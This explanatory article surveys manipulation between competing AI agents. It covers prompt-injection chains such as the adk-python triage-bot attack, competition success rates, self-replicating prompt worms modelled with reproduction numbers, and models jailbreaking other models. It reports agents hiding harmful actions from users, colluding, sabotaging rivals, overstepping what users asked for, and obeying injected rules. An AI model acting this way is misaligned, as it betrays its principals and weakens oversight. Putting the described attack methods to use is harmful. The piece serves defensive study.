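# Adversarial manipulation between competing AI agents and what it means for oversight

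## Agents, the people they act for, and what counts as manipulation

An AI agent is a language model that someone has given a goal and a set of tools (a web browser, an email account, a command line) and that then takes many steps on its own. An agent can fix a bug itself, whereas a chatbot only explains how. Agents now also read each other's messages, and often the other agent works for somebody else. For example, an agent that shops for one person has to read what another person's selling agent writes. One agent can manipulate the other into acting against the interests of the person it serves, sometimes using only text. Researchers want to know how this happens, whether competition by itself pushes agents toward it, and how much of it the humans in charge can still see and stop.

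Most work on AI safety has looked at one system at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that this leaves a gap, because aligning every agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users want different things. For example, an agent that serves a seller loyally can still harm the buyer.

### How an agent works

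Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents run on much the same cycle:

1. A program around the model, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model takes in the prompt and produces text, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or fetch a web page.
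3. If the text is a tool request, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole prompt, now longer, back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the model the full history each time, so a sentence added at step 3 is still in the model's input at step 300, unless the prompt grew too long and the harness replaced it with a shorter version.

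Everything the agent learns about the world arrives in one stream of text, including the owner's order, a supplier's web page and messages from other agents. Some of this text is labelled. Codex gives messages a role, and the roles rank from system at the top through developer and user down to assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users different levels of authority, which determine what the model should do when those instructions conflict. The model is supposed to respect this ranking, but it has no separate internal mechanism to enforce it.

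*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the field's contents separately from the command, so that the database never interprets them as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and at that level there is no difference between data and instructions. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the screening model to approve it, the model may do so. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that engineers should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a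 helper with real powers whom an outsider can talk into using them.

Some agents also keep what they read. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. OpenClaw stores an agent's operating instructions and long-term memory in ordinary files, all of which the agent can edit, and it puts the instruction files back into the prompt on every turn. If the agent copies a stranger's message into one of those instruction files, the message can come back later looking like the agent's own notes. By default, OpenClaw also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check for things to do, so this can happen without the owner present.

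### Principals and the relations between agents

Because everything reaches an agent in one stream, a lot depends on whose instructions ought to count. The person or organisation an agent acts for is usually called its principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. Claude owes the other party in a negotiation honesty and consideration, but does not represent them and need not follow their instructions. The same goes for the other party's agent. Claude should treat any instructions in an email or a web page as information about that email or page.

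That rule is clear, but an agent can only apply it if it knows who is speaking. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority, because a name on a chat message proves very little.

The risk one agent poses to another depends on the relationship between them. In the simplest arrangement, both belong to one owner's system. A coordinating agent, or orchestrator, assigns pieces of a job to subagents and collects the results. Under Anthropic's rules, the orchestrator acts as a principal for the subagents and treats what they send back as information, not as commands. The main danger is that an outsider takes control of one part and uses it against the rest of the system. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls one version of this "inter-agent trust escalation", in which a compromised agent claims a false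 identity or permissions it lacks and the orchestrator does not check.

Peers with different owners have interests that partly overlap. A buyer and a seller, for example, both gain from a deal but disagree about the price. Hammond and colleagues think the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed in this way. They use "conflict" for any outcome of such an interaction where another outcome would have made one party better off and nobody worse off. This includes wars as well as negotiations that collapse over a misunderstanding.

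Direct opponents share no interests, because whatever one gains, the other loses, as in a two-player game for a fixed prize. Peers are arguably more exposed to manipulation through messages than direct opponents are. An agent in a pure contest can ignore everything its opponent writes and lose little, whereas a buyer's agent has to read the seller's agent's offer to make a deal.

Whether two agents compete does not depend only on who owns them. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that share a road and belong to different people, but have nearly identical interests because neither wants a crash. Conversely, one company can give two of its own agents tasks that cannot both succeed. "Competing agents" therefore covers agents with different principals or different tasks, wherever one's gain can be another's loss.

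### Where agents of different owners already meet

Agents meet most often in code repositories. Programmers propose changes to a shared program through pull requests, which the program's maintainers, or the maintainers' agents, review before accepting. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives figures from the hosting service GitHub, which also publishes an annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). In September 2026, about 110 million pull requests began with an agent's draft, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. These figures don't measure how often agents encounter each other, and presumably many of the drafts went to a human reviewer or never left one company. Still, a maintainer's agent that reviews outside contributions now reads a great deal of text from agents it has no reason to trust.

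Marketplaces for agent add-ons are another. OpenClaw, released in January 2026, has a marketplace of "skills", and Microsoft reports 336 malicious plugins there, including some that posed as trading bots and stole login details. Microsoft also points out that an add-on can do harm without malicious code, because plain-language instructions inside it are enough to change an agent's behaviour. Direct bargaining between agents over goods seems to be at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described true multi-agent systems as in their infancy but predicted that contact between agents in codebases and markets would grow soon.

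Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where agents post and vote while their owners watch. Meta agreed to buy it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Shapira and colleagues cite 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 active agents, though these had produced over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Agents may not have written all of it. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* raises this doubt but concludes, from the volume of content and other signs, that much of the site is probably machine-written.

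### Kinds of manipulation

Manipulation here means getting another agent to act against its principal's interests through what it reads or is led to believe. A hypothetical example helps distinguish the forms of manipulation and two closely related concepts. A company's agent has been told to buy 200 office chairs, and a furniture dealer's agent is trying to sell them.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
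|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that an agent should treat as data but obeys as an instruction | The seller's agent hides an order to accept the list price in its product sheet, and the buyer's agent accepts. |
| Jailbreak | An input that gets a model to do what its safety training tells it to refuse | The seller's agent dresses up a request as fiction, and the buyer's agent writes fake customer reviews that it would otherwise refuse to write. |
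| Deceptive argument | A claim, omission or choice of words that leads an agent to a false belief | The seller's agent invents a rival customer, and the buyer's agent raises its offer. |
| Collusion | Agents that are supposed to compete acting together at the expense of a third party | The agents of two rival dealers hold to the same minimum price, and the buyer pays it. |
| Sabotage | Deliberate damage to another agent's work, tools or access | The seller's agent floods the buyer's agent with messages until a cheaper dealer's offer expires unread. |

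People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and a single message can do both. In a prompt injection, the instruction comes from someone without the authority to give it. An order to accept the list price would be proper from the buyer, but not from the seller. A jailbreak asks for something the model should refuse whoever makes the request. Other taxonomies use different categories. Microsoft's "goal hijacking", for example, covers instructions that look like part of the legitimate task but redirect the agent to a different end, which in the terms above is mostly a subtle form of prompt injection.

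Deceptive arguments work even when it is clear whose instructions an agent should follow. In the example, the buyer's agent takes orders only from the buyer and reasons sensibly from what it has read, but it still overpays. Even a perfect separation between data and instructions would not have helped, because the false claim about a rival customer was data, not an instruction.

It is also harder to say where deceptive argument begins. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines deception as making a false claim, hiding information, or using wording that invites a wrong belief. Including all hidden information makes this definition too broad for bargaining. A sensible seller keeps the lowest price it would take to itself, and a sensible buyer expects this. But staying silent about a known defect in the chairs is deceptive, because it gives the buyer a false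 picture of the goods. Counting all persuasion as manipulation would also be too broad. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) lists persuasion with deception and sabotage among the things competing agents may do to each other, but a seller's agent that truthfully explains why its chairs last longer has not manipulated anyone.

Collusion and sabotage fit the definition of manipulation less well. When two dealers' agents collude to keep prices high, both serve their own dealers well, but they harm the buyer, whose agent may have read nothing false. Sabotage can work without the other agent reading anything, for instance by locking it out of an account. Collusion and sabotage still belong to the subject because competing agents can use them to exploit others, and because a human supervisor can be the third party who is harmed.

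### Who chose the manipulation

Suppose the records show that the dealer's agent invented a rival customer. The dealer may have told it to. Or the dealer may have told it to win the negotiation whatever it took, and the agent came up with the lie. Or the dealer may have asked it to sell some chairs, said nothing about winning or lying, and got a lie anyway. The buyer loses the same money each time, and the message may be the same word for word. As evidence about agents, though, these are very different events:

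- a human attacker chose the manipulation and used an agent to deliver it;
- an agent had orders to win, or permission to deceive, and chose manipulation as the means;
- an agent had orders neither to attack nor to deceive, and manipulated another agent anyway.

When a human attacker is behind the message, a successful attack helps a defender judge how easily the buyer's agent can be manipulated. It shows almost nothing about what the seller's agent would do if left alone. The attacker would have the same motive even if agents never competed with each other.

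The seller's agent is more informative because it was ordered to win and had to find the method itself. But these models are trained extensively to follow instructions, and "win at any cost" sounds a lot like permission. An experiment like this measures some mixture of obedience and skill, and it is hard to say how much of the behaviour would remain under a milder instruction. *Evolving Deception* (2026) deals with part of this problem by running its bidding agents under two conditions, one that allowed deception and one that did not mention it. This separates the effect of permission from other influences, though the bidders still have something to win in both conditions.

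Only manipulation that nobody asked for can directly show whether competition itself leads agents to exploit each other. Without an instruction to manipulate, the remaining explanations are the agent's situation (a rival, a scarce resource, a task that the rival is blocking) and any habits the model picked up in training. Anthropic's August study reports both sabotage and collusion among agents that had not been instructed to do either. The sabotage came from coding agents with incompatible tasks.

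Even such a case does not show that competition caused the behaviour, because a model whose training left it prone to lying might lie about as often without a competitor. To find out, an experimenter would need to run the same agent on the same task without the rival and compare the two. Competition could also lead to exploitation more slowly, through selection. If developers and customers keep the agents that get the best results, and manipulation gets results, then manipulative agents could spread without anyone asking for one. A single negotiation cannot reveal that, however carefully the experimenter words the instructions.

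Orders to win are hard to distinguish from an ordinary task, since nearly every commercial agent is told to do well for its principal. "Get us a good price" is not an order to deceive, and "maximise profit" is not quite one either, though it comes closer. A reasonable test is whether the instructions mention beating someone, or permit deception or attack. If they do neither, the manipulation was the agent's own choice, but the more strongly the instructions emphasise results, the less we can learn from that choice about the effect of competition alone.

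## Prompt injection from one agent to another and how it spreads

Prompt injection is the best-documented way to turn an agent against its principal. In nearly all of the cases below, a human attacker wrote the injected text or built the program that wrote it. The cases are therefore evidence of how agents respond to injection, not of whether agents would attack others without being told to. They are still relevant to competing agents because an injected instruction works equally well whether a person or a rival's agent wrote it.

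An injection into a single agent can only misuse the powers of that agent. If the agent can do nothing except read web pages and summarise them, the worst result is a false summary. Agents that pass work to each other remove this limit, in four steps:

1. Text from outside reaches an agent whose job is to read it, such as one that sorts incoming email.
2. That agent, which has few powers, obeys an instruction in the text.
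3. It sends a request to a second agent, which has more powers and trusts the first.
4. The second agent does something that the outsider had no way of ordering directly.

*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a July 2025 set of demonstrations by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes one in which a user asks a group of agents to summarise a web page. The agent that reads the page finds code and an instruction to run it, and hands the code to a second agent, which runs it. A variant splits the attack across two pages. The first gets the reading agent to save a false user preference that any code it finds should go straight to the code-running agent. The second then only has to contain code. A filter that inspects each page separately could easily miss this attack, because the instruction and the code never appear together.

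### The Google repository

Lisichkin (2026), a researcher at Pillar Security, found the same route in a real project. *I'll Just Call You* describes adk-python, the public repository for a Google toolkit that developers use to build agents. Google ran two kinds of agent there. A triage agent read pull requests from anyone, and its three tools let it fetch a request's details, add a label and post a comment. A more powerful agent reviewed code or followed free-form instructions, but it started only when someone with the right standing in the project summoned it by name in a comment.

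The weak point was the account the triage agent used to post its comments, an ordinary user account called adk-bot with collaborator status. The check guarding the powerful agent was based on who posted the summons, so a summons from adk-bot would pass.

Lisichkin built a copy of this arrangement in a lab and took the attack through all four steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request. Its description looks like a normal contribution, but it also presents summoning the powerful agent as a routine part of triage.
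2. The triage agent posts the summons. It had ignored earlier versions of the injection, apparently because its standing instructions told it to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once the injection looked like part of those guidelines.
3. The repository sees a summons from a collaborator and starts the powerful agent, with the outsider's text as its instructions.
4. The powerful agent runs commands for the outsider. Its configuration set no limit on which commands it could run, so it could read an access token (a kind of password for programs) and give it away.

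The stolen token allowed an attacker to edit other people's comments, submit an approving review under the name of GitHub's automation account, dismiss requests for review and change labels, but not to change the project's code. Lisichkin worked out how an attacker might use these permissions. The attacker submits a pull request containing malicious code and waits until a human has sorted it and asked a colleague to review it. Then the attacker opens a second pull request containing the injection. The hijacked agent goes back to the first pull request and rewrites the human's comment so that it seems to ask for an automated review. It then posts an approval and removes the pending request for a human reviewer, so a maintainer who looks at the page sees a completed review even though none took place.

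Google accepted the report in June 2026 and hardened the repository, but it paid no reward. It reasoned that a maintainer still had to merge the malicious code, since nothing merged automatically after a bot's review. Google also told Lisichkin that other internal processes would have stopped the attack unless the attacker deceived more people.

This reply is correct, since the agents could not have put code into the project by themselves, but the attack targeted the information the maintainer would use to decide. Human review is a weaker safeguard when the agents under attack can also rewrite what the human reads.

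Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system, but Lisichkin demonstrated the third and fourth steps only in the copy. On the live repository, another researcher had already got the triage agent to repeat planted text, which confirms the second step. There is no sign that a criminal ever used the route.

Over the weekend after Lisichkin found the problem, Google added a new pair of agents with the same flaw. One analysed every new issue that outsiders posted, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a collaborator asked for it. The first agent again posted as adk-bot, so an injected issue could get it to ask for the fix. The second agent could only run commands that began with "git" or "gh", two standard tools for managing code. This restriction gave little protection, because git can start other programs and nothing checked the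 files the agent wrote. The agent's environment also held a long-lived token for adk-bot and a key to a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin could not establish whether the token would have allowed direct changes to the main code. Google had removed the new agents by 2 July. On 16 July it pointed out that code passed through a further internal import and review before it reached the codebase, and on 21 July it confirmed a fix.

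These agents all worked for Google, so they weren't competing with each other. But the triage agent's job was to read contributions from strangers, and another company's coding agent could write one.

### How often agents obey injected text

The largest measurement comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with support from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

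Participants chose among 41 scenarios. In each, they wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

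In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. Some scenarios also required the agent to give a false justification for what it had done. Users could read the full log of the agent's actions, but these logs are long, and most people read only the answer.

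Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke a much larger share of scenarios at least once: 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 (excluding four pilot scenarios) and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second measure is arguably more relevant to defenders, since attackers can keep trying. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that attackers had exhausted the models' weaknesses. Repeated attempts make a 0.5% success rate less reassuring than it sounds. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success. They aren't independent, because people learn from failures and some scenarios are harder than others, so the 63% figure is only illustrative.

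The headline rates also leave out attacks that worked but were visible in the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer didn't reveal the action in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% headline rate. Opus 4.5, the strongest, gave an answer that hid the harmful action only about 24% of the time, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts, or four times its headline rate. A user who read only the final answer would therefore have missed about half of the successful hijackings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and about a quarter of those of Opus 4.5.

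Several features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Attackers saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked companies to switch off their extra filters, and most models ran without a reasoning step before their answers. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. But the attackers got only one message, whereas a rival's agent in a negotiation could adapt to each reply.

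The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

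The reruns also showed that attacks transfer mostly from more resistant models to weaker ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to reach many firms' agents would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant model available. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

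### Whether injection can be cured

David C doubted that prompt injection can be completely fixed, because language models do not separate data from instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating them would not be enough. Suppose a furniture dealer emails a buyer's agent to say that the buyer's manager has already approved a higher price. The email contains no instruction. The agent should pay that price if the manager did approve it and refuse otherwise, so it has to judge whether the claim is true, even though the attacker writes it.

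Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether passing on information is appropriate depends on five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions the sender may share it. They ask the same five questions about an agent's actions. An injection is then a false answer to one of these questions. A message disguised as a system notice gives a false sender, and the dealer's email gives a false condition by claiming the manager's approval.

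They then prove a short theorem. Take two situations that look exactly the same to the agent, including everything it has been able to verify. One is honest, and the agent ought to act. The other is an attacker's imitation of it, and acting would be a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts. Because the agent has the same information in both situations, *p* must be the same in both. So:

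- in the attack, the agent makes a mistake with probability *p*;
- in the honest situation, it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p*.

The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training can change *p*, but it cannot reduce the sum.

The proof is correct, but how much it matters depends on how often such pairs of situations occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem does not show that every deployment contains such a pair. If the buyer's agent can look up approvals in the company's own records, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. The "always" in the title therefore depends on a further, informal claim that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each method of checking covers only some of them. This seems plausible for an agent that handles open-ended correspondence with strangers, but much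 less so for one that pays invoices only when they match an order in the company's books.

The two kinds of mistake also aren't equally harmful. For large payments, a company can set *p* to zero and send every unclear case to a person, which takes time but costs no money. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that consulting the user can resolve the ambiguity. Their conclusion concerns agents that act entirely on their own, which do face the trade-off.

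The Google case was not a pair of this kind, because GitHub had recorded that an outsider opened the pull request. A system that kept track of this could have distinguished the outsider's text from a collaborator's request, but the check was based only on the last account to handle the text. At least some injections that work today therefore succeed because of ordinary design errors that engineers can fix.

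In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's most striking experiment, a user asked an email assistant only to read and summarise, and an attacking model wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a reply anyway. Both the assistant and the attacker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker got feedback after each failure and could make three separate runs of up to 15 emails. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, seemingly giving permission. The assistant had treated the unoptimised version as a third party's claim, but it treated the forged message as the user's own words. The best emails also worked without further changes on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of scenarios and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

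These are shares of scenarios after up to 45 attempts, so they are not comparable with the competition's 0.5% per attempt. The set-up was also close to the conditions of the theorem. The assistant was instructed to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first, and it had no tool for checking whether the quoted message was genuine. The experiment therefore shows how badly an agent can do when it can't verify anything, and an agent with access to the user's sent mail might do better.

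Existing defences did poorly in related tests. Two widely available classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing emails with a false claim of permission from nearly identical emails without one, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores this low are roughly what one should expect, because the classifiers were given only the email and not the user's request, and a false claim of permission can read exactly like a true one.

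Surprisingly, SecAlign, a version of the Llama model with extra training against injection, did worse than ordinary Llama. When the user had not authorised any sending, SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the emails that falsely claimed permission, and ordinary Llama replied to 54.0%. But the two models also replied to 85.1% and 49.8% of the emails without the false claim, so the claim made only a small difference, and most of the failure came from both models overstepping what the user had asked for.

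Agents were much less likely to contact outsiders at a colleague's request when the user had set clear limits. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message combined a permitted internal task with a request to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The test included no attacker, so it can't show that a stated limit would hold against a determined one. Still, much of the agents' apparent gullibility seems to come from users not telling them the limits of their authority.

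### Messages that copy themselves

An injected prompt can also include an instruction to pass the prompt on to other agents. It then replicates itself somewhat like a computer worm, but it can spread without a software flaw as long as agents read each other's messages and follow the instructions in them.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of this spread in *Prompt Infection*. Their message had four parts: text that overrode the agent's instructions, a task to carry out, a note that collected data along the way, and an order to repeat the whole message to the next agent. The note let agents with different abilities work together. In a data theft attack, an agent that read documents picked up the message, an agent with database access added customer records to the note, and an agent that could write code sent the records to the attacker.

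Lee and Tiwari compared this with an attack that did not copy itself. When every agent could see the whole conversation, copying often helped but wasn't essential, and the non-replicating attack did somewhat better at data theft with more than three agents. When each agent saw only part of the history from earlier agents, the non-replicating attack rarely got past the second agent, and only the self-replicating one kept working as the number of agents grew. Of the two models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the stronger GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring attacks, but once compromised it copied the message more accurately and carried out the attack's task more reliably.

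Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) studied the idea in a more realistic setting, an internal platform where more than 100 agents ran continuously, each on behalf of a person. The agents used several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to variants of the GPT-5 class. They posted in a forum, sent each other private messages, traded goods and had interacted for weeks. A timer activated each agent every few minutes.

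The researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to fetch private data about its principal's wallet, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for, and took up capacity that the agents needed for their own work.

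The test group was small, and the agents knew each other from the platform, which may have made them more trusting than rival firms' agents would be. The result shows that a message can spread between different people's agents with no further help from the attacker, but not how far it would have spread among all 100 agents.

In Shapira and colleagues' two-week test of OpenClaw agents, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent the researcher did not own, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later edited the document to add harmful rules, such as an instruction to try to shut down other agents. Ash refused about half the time at first but eventually complied in every case after the instructions were reworded. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained the document without being told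 to. A link is in one respect more dangerous than a fixed message, because the attacker can change the contents after the link has spread. Shapira and colleagues do not report that the other agents went on to obey the rules.

### When a message spreads and when it dies out

Whether a self-replicating message takes off depends on its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. For messages between agents, a simple version is:

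R = contacts per step × chance of compliance × steps active

Contacts per step is the number of agents to which an infected agent sends the message in each round. The chance of compliance is the probability that a recipient obeys and becomes infected itself. Steps active is the number of rounds for which an agent keeps sending. If *R* is above 1, each generation of infections tends to be larger than the one before, and if it is below 1 the spread dies out. Neither Lee and Tiwari nor Microsoft Research report a value of *R*, so the numbers in this table are invented:

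| Invented case | Contacts per step | Chance of compliance | Steps active | R | New infections in generations 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant agents | 2 | 50% | 3 | 3 | 3, 9, 27 |
| More resistant agents | 2 | 15% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 |
| One forward per agent | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 |

Each message still has a 15% chance of working on the agents in the second row, but that is low enough to stop the spread from growing. A spread that dies out can still do harm first. With *R* = 0.9, one infected agent leads to an average of 10 infections, including its own, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

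Microsoft's message belongs in the third row, although with much higher compliance. Its instructions were for each agent to pick one target, so it spread along a chain instead of multiplying. As long as an agent forwards the message only once each time it arrives, *R* equals the chance of compliance and can't exceed 1. A single refusal also ends the chain. All six agents complied, which suggests that compliance in this group was high, because six successes in a row would have only a 1 in 64 chance if the true compliance rate were 50%. The message lasted as long as it did because it returned to agents that had already forwarded it, and they obeyed it again.

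By changing only a few words, the attacker could have instructed each agent to forward the message to two targets. If every agent had complied and no targets overlapped, there would have been 127 infections by the sixth round of forwarding, more than enough to cover a platform of about 100 agents.

No spread can keep growing at its initial rate, because more and more of the messages reach agents that already have them. The usual description of this is the logistic curve. If *N* is the number of agents, *I* the number infected and *r* the growth rate at the start, then the number of new infections per unit of time is:

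r × I × (1 − I/N)

The last factor, the share of agents still uninfected, is close to 1 at first, so early growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when half of the agents are infected, and then slows toward zero. In another invented example, with 50 agents, one infected at the start and *r* = 1, the number infected is about 7 at time 2, 26 at time 4, 45 at time 6 and 49 at time 8. By the time anyone notices that a tenth of the agents are infected, only a couple of rounds may remain before half of them are. This simple version assumes that infected agents stay infected and that any agent can meet any other.

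Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Infecting all the agents took an average of 4.7 turns with 10 agents and 6.3 turns with 20. Doubling the population added less than two turns, which is roughly what one would expect if the infection spreads nearly exponentially at the start. However, these agents were easy targets because the message directly overrode their standing instructions instead of arriving inside a document.

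In the town, the spread also depended heavily on how many steps an infection stayed active. The agents retrieved only the three memories with the highest scores, which were based partly on how important a model rated each memory. Lee and Tiwari's message included an instruction to give it the top importance rating, and GPT-4o rated it 10 out of 10. Without that instruction, GPT-4o rated the message 1.94, other memories displaced it, and the infection died out after three turns. OpenClaw agents reread their instruction files on every turn, so they could stay infected for much longer if a message got into one of those files.

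The number of contacts can matter just as much. Shapira and colleagues had someone pose as Ash's owner and ask it to spread a false emergency warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and others who weren't on it. An agent with a long contact list can therefore produce a large *R* in one step, even if only a few recipients comply.

The competition's success rates give a rough estimate of compliance. At a rate of 8.5%, an infected agent would have to send more than about 12 messages for *R* to exceed 1, and at 0.5% more than 200. But those rates average over many bad attempts, and someone releasing a self-replicating message would pick the best one. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models at least 44% of the time, and at that rate three messages per agent are enough. The competition's attacks did not have to copy themselves and were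 each fitted to a particular scenario, so a self-replicating message would probably do worse. The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently. If thousands of agents run on the same model, a message that works on one is likely to work on most of them.

Compliance can also fall during an attack. On Microsoft's platform, a few agents began to post warnings about suspicious messages, although their instructions contained at most a general request to protect private data. One wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. These protective messages spread through the same channels as the attacks. Microsoft Research gives no success rates from before and after the warnings, so it is unclear whether the warnings would have been enough to bring *R* below 1. Platform operators can lower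 *R* more directly, for example by limiting how many times agents can forward a message.

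## One model jailbreaking another

People wrote most of the injections described so far. A model can do this work instead, and it can also write jailbreaks for another model, the target. The procedure is a loop:

1. Someone gives the attacking model a goal and, usually, advice on how to pursue it.
2. The attacker writes a message to the target.
3. The target replies, often with a refusal.
4. The attacker reads the reply, looks for what the target objected to, and tries a different approach.
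5. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or the attacker has used up its attempts.

Developers can train a model to resist a known jailbreak, but an attacking model can try something new after each refusal, and it needs a person only for the first step. In all the experiments below, researchers told the attacker to jailbreak the target, so the results are not evidence that a model would do so without being told to.

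### Four attackers and nine targets

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, as attackers. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models about each of 70 harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons, poison and cybercrime. The targets could not see the attackers' reasoning. All four attackers had the same system prompt, which explained how to deal with refusals and suggested persuasive tactics. Three models, two of which were also targets, rated every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

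The study, published in *Nature Communications*, reports an overall success rate of 97.14%. This is the share of requests (68 of 70) for which at least one reply earned the top score, with any attacker, against any target, at any turn. Each request produced 4 × 9 × 10 = 360 replies, so the figure is not the chance that a single attack works.

The rates for individual models seem to follow the same method, since each is a whole number of seventieths:

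| Role | Model | Requests with a top score, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, against any of nine targets | DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (90%) |
| | Grok 3 Mini | 61 (87%) |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 (71%) |
| | Qwen3 235B | 9 (13%) |
| Target, against any of four attackers | DeepSeek-V3 | 63 (90%) |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 (71%) |
| | Qwen3 30B | 50 (71%) |
| | GPT-4o | 43 (61%) |
| | o4-mini | 24 (34%) |
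| | Llama 3.1 70B | 23 (33%) |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 (3%) |

The article's main text gives no rates for the other two targets, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. None of these figures is the chance that one attacker jailbreaks one target in one conversation. The share of individual replies that received the top score is far lower, ranging from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime across the seven categories of request. But those rates understate the danger, because they include the harmless replies at the start of each conversation, and an attacker needs only one useful answer.

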